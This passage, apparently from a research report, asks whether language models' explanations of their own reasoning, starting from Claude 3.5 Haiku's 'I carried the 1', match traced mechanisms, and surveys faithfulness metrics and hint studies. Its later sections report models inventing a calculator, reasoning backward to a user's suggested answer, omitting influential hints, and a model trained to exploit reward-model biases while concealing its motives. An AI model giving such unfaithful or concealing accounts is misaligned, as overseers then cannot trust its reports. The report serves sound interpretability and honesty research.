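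When Kruthoff removed that last MLP, the models still got at least 90% of digits right in sums without carries. In sums where only the hundreds digit needed a carry, accuracy on that digit fell to 14%. Adding 1 to the models' output by hand brought it back to 86%, so most of the errors came from the missing 1. When one attention head was removed instead, the models still carried where they should, but they also added a 1 to many digits that didn't need it.

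Transformers can thus learn to carry. It is less clear whether large models trained on general text do so. Kruthoff claims only suggestive evidence that three fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models do.

### Which descriptions can be true together

The circles and Haiku's two paths are easy to reconcile. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" gives the last digit, as the small circles do, and an estimate of the sum gives its approximate size, as the large circles do. The findings on one-digit tokens need not conflict with either, because writing 402 one digit at a time is a different task from producing it as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their results might not extend to models that split numbers into digits.

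The circles and the collection of rules are harder to reconcile, because both are meant to explain addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Some of the disagreement is about terms, since a neuron that responds whenever the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 both follows a simple rule and marks one position on the period-5 circle. *Modular Arithmetic* similarly treats many rules as fragments of its digit circuits, based on a small study of individual neurons. The substantive dispute is whether the neurons work as coordinated parts of one procedure. The researchers' experiments with switching off neurons don't settle this, because on either view the damage could be confined to certain sums.

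The digit-circuit and circle accounts also differ on how a model computes the tens digit, and this difference matters most for carrying. A model that adds the tens as a separate column must then add the carry, while a model that gets the size of the sum from the two whole numbers doesn't need that step. Researchers have described Llama 3 8B in the first way and Llama 3.1 8B in the second, although the two models are closely related.

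### What remains of "I carried the 1"

Haiku's account made three claims about the calculation: that it added the ones, carried a 1, and added the tens together with the 1. The descriptions bear on these claims as follows:

| Description | Adding the ones | Carrying a 1 | Adding the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (Kantamneni and Tegmark; Feucht and colleagues) | Partly supported, by the small circles | Against: no carry is needed | Against: large circles use the whole numbers |
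| Rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | Partly supported, by rules about remainders | Against: no rule type is a carry | Against: ranges of results instead |
| Digit circuits (*Modular Arithmetic*) | Supported | Open: the carry is not in the units neurons | Supported only for sums without carries |
| One column ahead (Baeumel and colleagues) | Supported, but the ones come last | Partly supported, from the next column only | Supported |
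| Small trained networks (Kruthoff) | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The claim about the ones digit has the most support, since every description includes some way of finding the last digit. The claim about carrying conflicts with the best-supported descriptions of models that produce the whole answer as one token, though the digit circuits in Llama leave some doubt for that model. It could be partly correct for a model that writes the answer digit by digit.

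None of these studies found a network that carries out the steps in the order described, finishing the ones before moving left to the tens. Even Kruthoff's networks, for which "I carried the 1" would be closest to true, add all the columns at once and deal with the carries afterwards. Those networks couldn't give that explanation themselves, because their vocabulary has only twelve symbols.

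## What would make an account true

Researchers need a definition of a true account, and a way to test for one, to judge whether Haiku's explanation describes what the network did. The answer of 95 was correct, carrying is a valid way to reach it, and most readers would accept the explanation, but the network could still have computed the answer another way.

### Convincing, correct and faithful

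*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to judge an explanation's *plausibility* (how convincing it is to people) separately from its *faithfulness* (how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output). An explanation may be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out. Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), also separates a faithful explanation from a correct argument for solving the task. For example, "carry the 1" is a correct argument for 95 whether or not the model carried anything.

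An account can be plausible without being faithful, and Haiku's description of carrying appears to be an example. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes how the program actually reached that prediction.

An account can also sound implausible and be true. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B replied that it had added 6 and 8 by working out the sum's remainder on each of six circles of different lengths. Most users would find this bizarre, yet it is close to what Feucht and colleagues found. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may also answer wrongly and still give a faithful account of how it got there, like a pupil who admits to forgetting the carry.

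People's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility. They can't measure its faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who already understood the model's process wouldn't need the explanation. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria found a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and a measure of faithfulness based on activation patching. They urge caution because their sample was small.

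Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A few sentences about a network leave out most of what it does, so Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded standards instead. By a graded standard, Haiku's account would be partly faithful.

### Grounding

An account might match the mechanism by luck, or because the model learned the right sentence in training. A third requirement, *grounding*, excludes such cases. The account must depend on the computation it describes, so that a different computation would have produced a different account.

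*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists grounding as one of four criteria for what Lindsey calls introspective awareness. He gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. The description is true but ungrounded, because the model didn't inspect its own architecture to produce it.

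Researchers who study chains of thought often ask the reverse question, whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement "causal faithfulness." Haiku's account cannot meet it because the account came after the answer, but it could still be grounded.

Lindsey's criteria give different results for "I carried the 1":

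- *Accuracy.* The description must be correct. On the published evidence, the claim about carrying is not. Lindsey himself mentions models' descriptions of their calculations as a case where accuracy can fail.
- *Grounding.* Nobody has tested this for Haiku's account. If the network doesn't carry, the words about carrying have no carry to depend on, but the words about the ones could depend on the 6-and-9 lookup feature. Researchers could replace that feature with the one for 9 and 9, leave the visible text unchanged, and see whether the explanation changes.
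- *Internality.* The computation must influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A description that the model could infer from its earlier outputs doesn't count. "I carried the 1" fails if one also counts the user's question as visible text, because anyone who knows school arithmetic could write it after seeing 36+59 and 95.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must internally register a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating neurons that push a model to write "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love". The report is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognise its state until it wrote the word. Whether Haiku represented anything like "I am carrying" is unknown, because the published graph of the conversation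 ends at 95.

Lindsey considers the last criterion difficult to demonstrate directly, and his own experiments offer only indirect evidence for it.

Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. A thermometer with the wrong scale responds to temperature but gives wrong readings. Likewise, a model's account could vary with its computation and still describe that computation wrongly every time.

### Three thought experiments

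Suppose a later model was trained on the published papers on Haiku's addition. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it says that one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Suppose also that it does add this way. Its account is faithful but not grounded, because it would give the same account even if it added by carrying. Researchers could test for this by altering the addition circuit and asking again to see whether the account changes. A user still learns how the model adds, but has no reason to trust its account of a computation that no paper has described.

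Suppose Haiku had replied that it first found the last digit, 5, then estimated the sum at about 92, and so got 95. Both intermediate results are right, but the order is wrong, because the estimate doesn't depend on the last digit. It mostly survived when Ameisen and colleagues shut down the last-digit path. However, any description of two steps in words has to mention one first. A follow-up question could establish whether the order was part of the claim, for example by asking whether a different last digit would have changed the estimate.

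In the last case, a woman learned to carry at school and has since met 36+59 so often that she remembers the answer. Asked how she got 95, she says she carried the 1. Her account is false this time because she answered from memory, though she first learned the answer by carrying and could carry again to defend it. If she had memorised 85 by mistake, she would now say 85, no matter how well she can carry. Haiku's reply contains the same justification, but there is no evidence that Haiku ever learned sums by carrying.

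### Could the account be true at a higher level?

One objection is that researchers are looking for carrying at the wrong level of description. It runs as follows:

1. A pocket calculator adds, although a description of its logic gates need not mention addition.
2. A description can therefore be true of a system even if its terms are missing from a correct description at a lower level.
3. Carrying belongs to a higher level of description than features and neurons.
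4. So "I carried the 1" may be true of Haiku, even though no feature in its graph stands for a carry.

The premises are sound, and they show that the lack of a feature labelled "carry" is not enough to decide whether a model carries. But the calculator example supports less than it seems to, because "adds" describes a result, while "carries" describes a step towards it. A device that looked up every sum in a table would still add, but whether a calculator carries depends on its wiring. In a common design, one wire passes the carry from each binary column to the next, and an engineer who holds that wire at zero will get exactly the wrong answers expected from a missed carry.

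*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states this requirement in general form. A low-level system $\mathcal{L}$ implements a high-level procedure $\mathcal{H}$ if there is a translation between them under which interventions have the same effects:

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the outcome of making change $i$ to the low-level system, $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the procedure, and $\tau$ translates low-level states into the procedure's terms. Changing the network and then translating the outcome should give the same result as translating the change and then applying it to the procedure.

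*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates such a test with a network that adds. The researchers match parts of the network to variables in a simple adding algorithm. To check whether a part has the same causal role as its matching variable, they replace its value with the value it has on another input, and make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm then give different outputs, the proposed match fails. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of such a failure.

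For Haiku, the school method has a variable $c$ for the carry from the ones:

$$36 + 59 = 10\,(3 + 5 + c) + 5, \qquad c = 1$$

With $c=0$ the result is 85. If Haiku carries at any level, some part of its activations must play the role of $c$. Replacing that part with its counterpart from 31+52, which has no carry, should turn 95 into 85. Neither paper on Haiku reports this experiment.

One published intervention is evidence against the claim that Haiku used the school method. In that method, the ones column supplies both the last digit and the carry, so a pupil who lost the result of 6+9 would know only that the answer was one of the twenty numbers from 80 to 99. When researchers suppressed Haiku's 6-and-9 lookup feature, its answers spread over only about five numbers. A defender of the account could reply that the carry survived elsewhere in the network, but would need to show where.

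The account should also fit the model's mistakes. Missing a carry from the ones column makes a sum ten too low. If Haiku's errors were ten too high as often as ten too low, describing its method as "carrying" would not explain how it adds, even at a higher level.

The definition is too loose if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, because the translation could then do the arithmetic itself and almost any network could count as carrying. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) is about whether causal abstraction is enough for mechanistic interpretability. Defending Haiku's account would require a translation simple enough that the network does the carrying, rather than the translation. Kruthoff's small trained networks, which have an identifiable carrying step, come closer to meeting this standard.

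### Testing an account by changing the question

Researchers have traced the circuits behind only a few answers, so most studies of faithfulness change the model's input and see how its output changes. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two such tests. In the *counterfactual test*, an editing program inserts words into the question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention those words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The other test turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer.

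Siegel and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B whether a text about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. The model explained that the horses could be scrawny or not. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", the model's answer shifted strongly, and it explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word, even though the reasoning is odd.

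A model could also pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask whether explanations mention influential words *more often* than words that make little difference. They measure a word's influence by how far it shifts the model's probabilities for the possible answers, from $P$ to $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

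The new test measures how strongly this shift correlates with whether the explanation mentions the word. It reversed one of the results. On the original test, Llama 2 70B's explanations seemed more faithful for common-sense questions (24.1% unfaithful) than for pairs of sentences like the one about the horses (29.3%). But the correlation was only 0.083 for the common-sense questions, where 0 means no relation, compared with 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The common-sense explanations tended to be wordy and to repeat much of the question.

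Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model might use different internal pathways for its answers and its explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models respond unpredictably to edits. Removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may still predict a text's sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed.

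Haiku's account would probably pass a counterfactual test. If a researcher changed 59 to 58, the answer should become 94, and an explanation based on the school method would mention the 8. This would confirm that the digits influenced the answer, which nobody disputes, but it wouldn't test the claim that Haiku carried the 1.

### Predicting a model's other answers

Another approach is to ask how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. The observer is a second language model, the predictor. It sees a question, the first model's answer and a closely related question, and predicts the first model's answer to the related one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it:

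$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The score (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy that the explanations deliver. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or an NSG of about 35%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made prediction worse.

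Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, averaging over five predictors. The models made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group a car should spare in a moral dilemma. The researchers took the related questions from the same datasets, usually choosing cases that differed from the original in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs from seven datasets and avoided the unnatural sentences that random insertions can produce.

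Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. By subject, NSG ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so the predictors did better without its explanations.

The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors answered wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

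These rates include cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so they don't show how often an explanation caused the error. Predictions can also fail because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Even a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

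### Why prediction does not establish procedure

Mayne and colleagues treat this gain as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth ran a related experiment with people as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). They interpreted better prediction more cautiously, as a sign that explanations are useful.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, even though the highlights don't show which words the model relied on.

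In the NSG study, explanations that could not depend on a model's computation still produced most of the gain. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The small remaining difference bears on whether models have privileged access to information about themselves.

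Part of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which predicted too many changes in the model's answers. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases without an explanation and 12–20% with one.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found further problems with using language models as predictors in a different test, which involved guessing how a model would classify texts. The predictors seemed mostly to give their own classifications, and explanations changed their guesses little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring "explanation" simply revealed the hidden names. NSG partly guards against the first problem by subtracting the score predictors get without explanations. The second is harder to rule out, because an explanation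 can improve predictions by supplying information unrelated to how the model decided.

Arithmetic shows that a false account of a model's method can still predict its answers. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But carrying the one and combining an estimate with a last digit both give 95 for 36+59, and the two methods agree on every other sum when done without error. A reader who believed that Haiku carries the one would correctly predict its answer to 37+58. NSG can't score sums that the model and the predictor both always get right, because the predictor's accuracy would be 1 with or without the explanation, and the formula would give 0/0.

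An explanation is better evidence of what influenced a model's answer when it helps predict the model's answers in other cases. If a model explains a diagnosis by citing the patient's age, and that explanation helps predict its diagnosis for an older patient, that is some evidence that age mattered. To tell apart two procedures that give the same answers, researchers have to examine the model's mistakes and its answers after an intervention, where the two procedures would lead to different results.

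## Accounts compared with mechanisms outside addition

For several other tasks, researchers have compared a model's stated reasoning with evidence of what caused its answer, and in some cases the two agree. The examples closest to addition are three short calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues traced. The model wrote out its steps before answering, so the text is a chain of thought rather than an explanation given afterwards. The steps still imply where each number came from, and the traced circuit can provide evidence for or against that.

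### A square root and two cosines

One problem required the square root of 0.64. In the attribution graph, the model gets its result by taking the square root of 64, as its written steps imply.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't compute directly. In one of them, the model falsely claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making up an answer without regard for the truth. It is less certain that the answer was a pure guess, because the graph could have missed part of the computation. The model might, for instance, have favoured certain digits because cosines fall near 1 or −1 more often than near 0.

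In the last problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. Its written steps go forward from the cosine to the answer, but the graph goes the other way:

$$\text{as written:}\quad \cos(23423) = 0.8, \quad 5 \times 0.8 = 4$$

$$\text{as traced:}\quad 4 \div 5 = 0.8$$

The model took the 4 from the user's message and worked out which cosine would lead to it. If 23423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.76, so the model's answer of 0.8 happens to be correct to one decimal place. Checking the number therefore wouldn't show a reader how the model got it.

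Lindsey and colleagues tested this circuit by suppressing its features in the real model. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying 8 made the model less likely to give a number beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

They then changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the number the user suggested. If the user suggested 3, for example, a cosine of 0.6 would give that answer. When they added suggestions to the square root problem, the model's reasoning included a little second-guessing, but it always gave the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer. This test doesn't depend on the graph or on the substitute model behind it.

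Together, the two tests give stronger evidence of a mismatch between account and mechanism for the hinted cosine than there is for carrying the 1. Varying the hint shows that the user's number determined the result, and the interventions support the finding that the model worked backward from that number by division. But this is only one problem, and the researchers call it somewhat artificial. They also began with a clear idea of what they might find, and they could not explain why the model used the user's answer in the first place.

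### A planned rhyme and an invented draft

Haiku also works backwards from a planned rhyme when it writes verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

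In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same stage, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

The researchers did not ask Haiku how it had written the line, and they did not ask for an account in the case of the circuit that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin either, so neither case shows a mismatch between account and mechanism. The circuit behind the line would have supported a reply that Haiku chose the rhyme first, and counted against a reply that it wrote word by word until a rhyme turned up.

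Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has given an account of writing a poem, but there is no circuit to compare it with. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked the model for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, then described six stages, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have jotted down phrases, pictured a family of elephants on the savanna, and "read the poem aloud several times" while adjusting the wording.

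We can reject some of Gemini's account without looking inside the network. Gemini could not read its text aloud before sending it. It also did not write hidden reasoning before replying, so it had nowhere to jot down phrases or revise a draft, and the poem in the reply was the only version it wrote.

Other parts of the account are harder to judge. Comșa and Shanahan allow that "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely correspond to activations that represent those characteristics, and that the claim to have chosen a rhyme scheme might correspond to how the rhyme in the first two lines influenced the later ones. But they don't consider the account introspection, because they think it far more likely that Gemini was imitating how people describe their own writing.

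The rhyme circuit in Haiku is a reason to judge each claim in such an account separately. Gemini could not have read aloud, but it may have been able to plan a rhyme before writing the line. Only examining the network could show whether it did. Comșa and Shanahan present the reply as a representative sample and did not set out to measure how often models invent such details.

### Diagnoses and the reasons given for them

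The medical cases include the best examples of agreement, though the agreement is mostly about content. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku to name one other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", then explained that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and that disturbed vision could mean it was becoming severe.

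The question does not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the condition were active before the model answered. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by features for blood pressure, and they promoted features for further symptoms, including vision problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a possible alternative diagnosis, were also active.

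When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those bile disorders. So preeclampsia was an intermediate result that affected the answer, and the model's rationale correctly includes it.

The agreement doesn't show that the rationale was based on this computation, because anyone with medical training could infer preeclampsia from the symptoms and the answer alone. The reported intervention concerns the choice of symptom, not the explanation that followed.

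Two similar cases also show agreement, though the researchers describe only the graphs for them:

- A woman had a sudden severe headache after exercise. Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness because it could indicate bleeding around the brain. Features for this kind of bleeding promoted the answer, but features for symptoms of meningitis were active too, although meningitis was not a very likely diagnosis.
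- A student had a fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Haiku suggested asking about a rash, to help distinguish meningitis from other causes. The graph shows features for a stiff neck activating features for meningitis, which promoted "rash".

Haiku's explanation matches its mechanism less closely in the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain could point to an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), that the answer would change the diagnostic approach, and that the man's current symptoms suggested heart failure.

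The graph supports part of this explanation. Features for both conditions were active and promoted the answer, and the heart failure features received input from the swelling and breathlessness. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had affected its choice.

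Haiku therefore named conditions that its network did represent, but the reasons it gave for choosing the question remain unconfirmed. Several heart-related features might just have promoted "chest pain" at the same time. The explanation is medically sound either way, so it is plausible, but that does not make it an accurate account of how Haiku chose the question.

### Hints that change answers

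Researchers can study the influence of hints, like the one in the cosine example, on a much larger scale by planting hints in questions and checking whether models mention them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this kind of test. Turpin's team gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically affected the models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned them.

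Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a person's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

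Young repeated the test with twelve open-weight models, some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates that Chen and colleagues found don't apply to reasoning models in general. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

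The kind of hint mattered too. When the hint was an answer attributed to the model earlier in the conversation, models acknowledged it in only 35.5% of cases. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also describes, found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That difference may be partly an effect of the test, because a model that reaches the right answer after a helpful hint may have solved the puzzle without using it and so have no influence to report.

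The measured rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a person's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The precise percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that omissions are common and that their frequency varies greatly between models.

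### Acknowledged in the reasoning, missing from the answer

Reasoning models often mention a hint in their chain of thought and then leave it out of the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint. The search covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
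|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, used hint-related words in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used none in any of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest share of cases with such words only in the reasoning, at 19.6%. Whether a model appears to disclose the hint can therefore depend on whether one reads its reasoning or its answer.

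Young notes that the word search misses paraphrases. It can also overcount, because the list includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. The reasoning contained at least one of the listed words in 97.5% of the cases with a professor's opinion, but in *Lie to Me* a language model judging full transcripts found an acknowledgement in only 53.9% of cases with this kind of hint.

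### Asking models directly what they relied on

A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without saying anything false. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models more directly, telling them to end each answer with a line that named any supplied information the answer depended on, or said "none". If a model follows a user's suggestion and then writes "none", it has made a claim that can be false.

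Zhou and colleagues tested whether a suggestion influenced the model's answer by removing it and asking the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four new attempts. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not followed the suggestion originally. They left out cases where the model had followed the suggestion and then gave the same answer in exactly two of the four attempts.

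Of the eleven frontier models they tested, nine acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also credited the suggestion in 65% and 23% of cases where it had made no difference. The researchers combine the two kinds of error in a score called balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{credited} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not credited} \mid \text{non-influential})\big]$$

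For GPT-5.5 this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66$, the highest score of the eleven models. A model that always credited the suggestion, or never did, would score 0.50. GPT-5 mini scores about 0.53, so a user can learn very little from its frequent acknowledgements.

Four new attempts give a noisy measure of influence. Suppose a model would give the suggested answer half the time without any suggestion. After giving that answer, it has a 31% chance of repeating it at most once in four attempts, so a suggestion with no effect could easily count as influential. But noise can't account for most of the models' errors, because training on labels produced in the same way raised the balanced accuracy of four smaller open models to between 0.85 and 0.90.

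The test also measures whether the answer depended on the suggestion, not whether the network used it. If the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion, the test counts the suggestion as non-influential. An account that cited the suggestion as an influence would then be marked wrong, even if the model's circuits had used it.

### What training can change

Zhou and colleagues improved the open models by training each one on corrected versions of its own responses. They kept the reasoning and answer but corrected the final line to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It also learned to distinguish cases where the user's suggestion had changed its answer from cases where it would have given that answer anyway.

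The skill was partly specific to the training examples. When the researchers trained a model only on users' suggestions, its reports became less accurate for other sources, such as retrieved passages. Training on four types of information improved its reports on all four and helped somewhat with new types. Even then, Qwen3-8B made errors in about one in six responses. The researchers do not claim that their method teaches introspection.

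Training a model to acknowledge influence in its chain of thought did not have the same effect. After this training, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, which is consistent with the difference Young found between the two.

Training can also make a model hide an influence. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training, and penalised it for referring to those biases. It learned to conceal its motives when asked about them. One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the biases were active when the model began such a verse. Suppressing these features cut the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%. Because the model had been trained not to mention the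 biases, its silence about them is not evidence that it lacked the information.

### The cases side by side

The last column rates the evidence for each finding, not how often models behave this way.

| Case | What the model claimed | What researchers found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 (procedure) | It took the square root | It did, using the root of 64 | Good for this problem: graph and varied hints |
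| Cosine without a hint (procedure) | It used a calculator | It had none, and the graph shows no calculation | Certain about the calculator, weaker about a pure guess |
| Cosine with a hint (procedure, influence) | It went from the cosine to the answer | It worked back from the user's 4 | Strong for this problem: graph, interventions and varied hints |
| Elephant poem, Comșa and Shanahan (procedure) | It made notes, read the poem aloud and revised it | It could do none of these | Certain for these claims, none for the rest |
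| Preeclampsia (content) | The symptoms suggested preeclampsia | Features for preeclampsia drove its question | Good: graph and intervention, but grounding untested |
| Chest pain (content, procedure) | The question would help with diagnosis and urgency | Both heart conditions were represented, but no clear comparison | Weak: graph only |
| Dallas and the rhyme (content, procedure) | Nobody asked for an account | It used Texas as a step and planned the rhyme | Good for the circuits, but no mismatch to assess |
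| Answer patterns, Turpin and colleagues (influence) | Reasons that omit the pattern | The pattern affected the answer | Good, but on models from 2023 |
| Planted hints, Chen and colleagues; Young (influence) | Reasons that often omit the hint | The hint changed the answer | Strong that omissions occur, less so for exact rates |
| Users' suggestions, Zhou and colleagues (influence) | Often, that it relied on nothing supplied | Without the suggestion, the answer changed | Strong across eleven models, with some noise in individual cases |
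| Reward-model biases (influence) | It kept its motive secret | Features for the biases promoted the extra verse | Good, but developers trained the secrecy |

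## Why training on human text produces reconstructed accounts

Lindsey and colleagues trace Haiku's mistaken account to its training, in which the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate routes. Their remark is brief, but the full argument has five steps:

1. In the longest stage of training, a model predicts the next token of existing text. It does better the more probability it gives to what the writer actually wrote.
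2. People who explain a sum like 36+59 usually say that they carried the 1.
3. The same training also builds circuits that add, and these need not resemble anything people write. Haiku's training text can't have described its circuits, because researchers traced them only once the model existed.
4. Nothing in this training compares a model's account with its mechanism.
5. So a model that has to say how it added will probably say what a person would say.

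An account of this kind is a *reconstruction* that the model builds from general knowledge of how people solve such problems, without drawing on the computation that took place. A reconstruction can still be true if the model happens to use the method described.

### What lowers the loss

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the *loss*. For each token, the loss is

$$L = -\ln p$$

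where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose the training data includes a pupil's homework: "6 plus 9 is 15, so I wrote the 5 and carried the 1." Just before "carried", a model that gives this word a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

Three imaginary networks show what the loss leaves out:

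| How the network adds | What it expects the pupil to write | Probability of "carried" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
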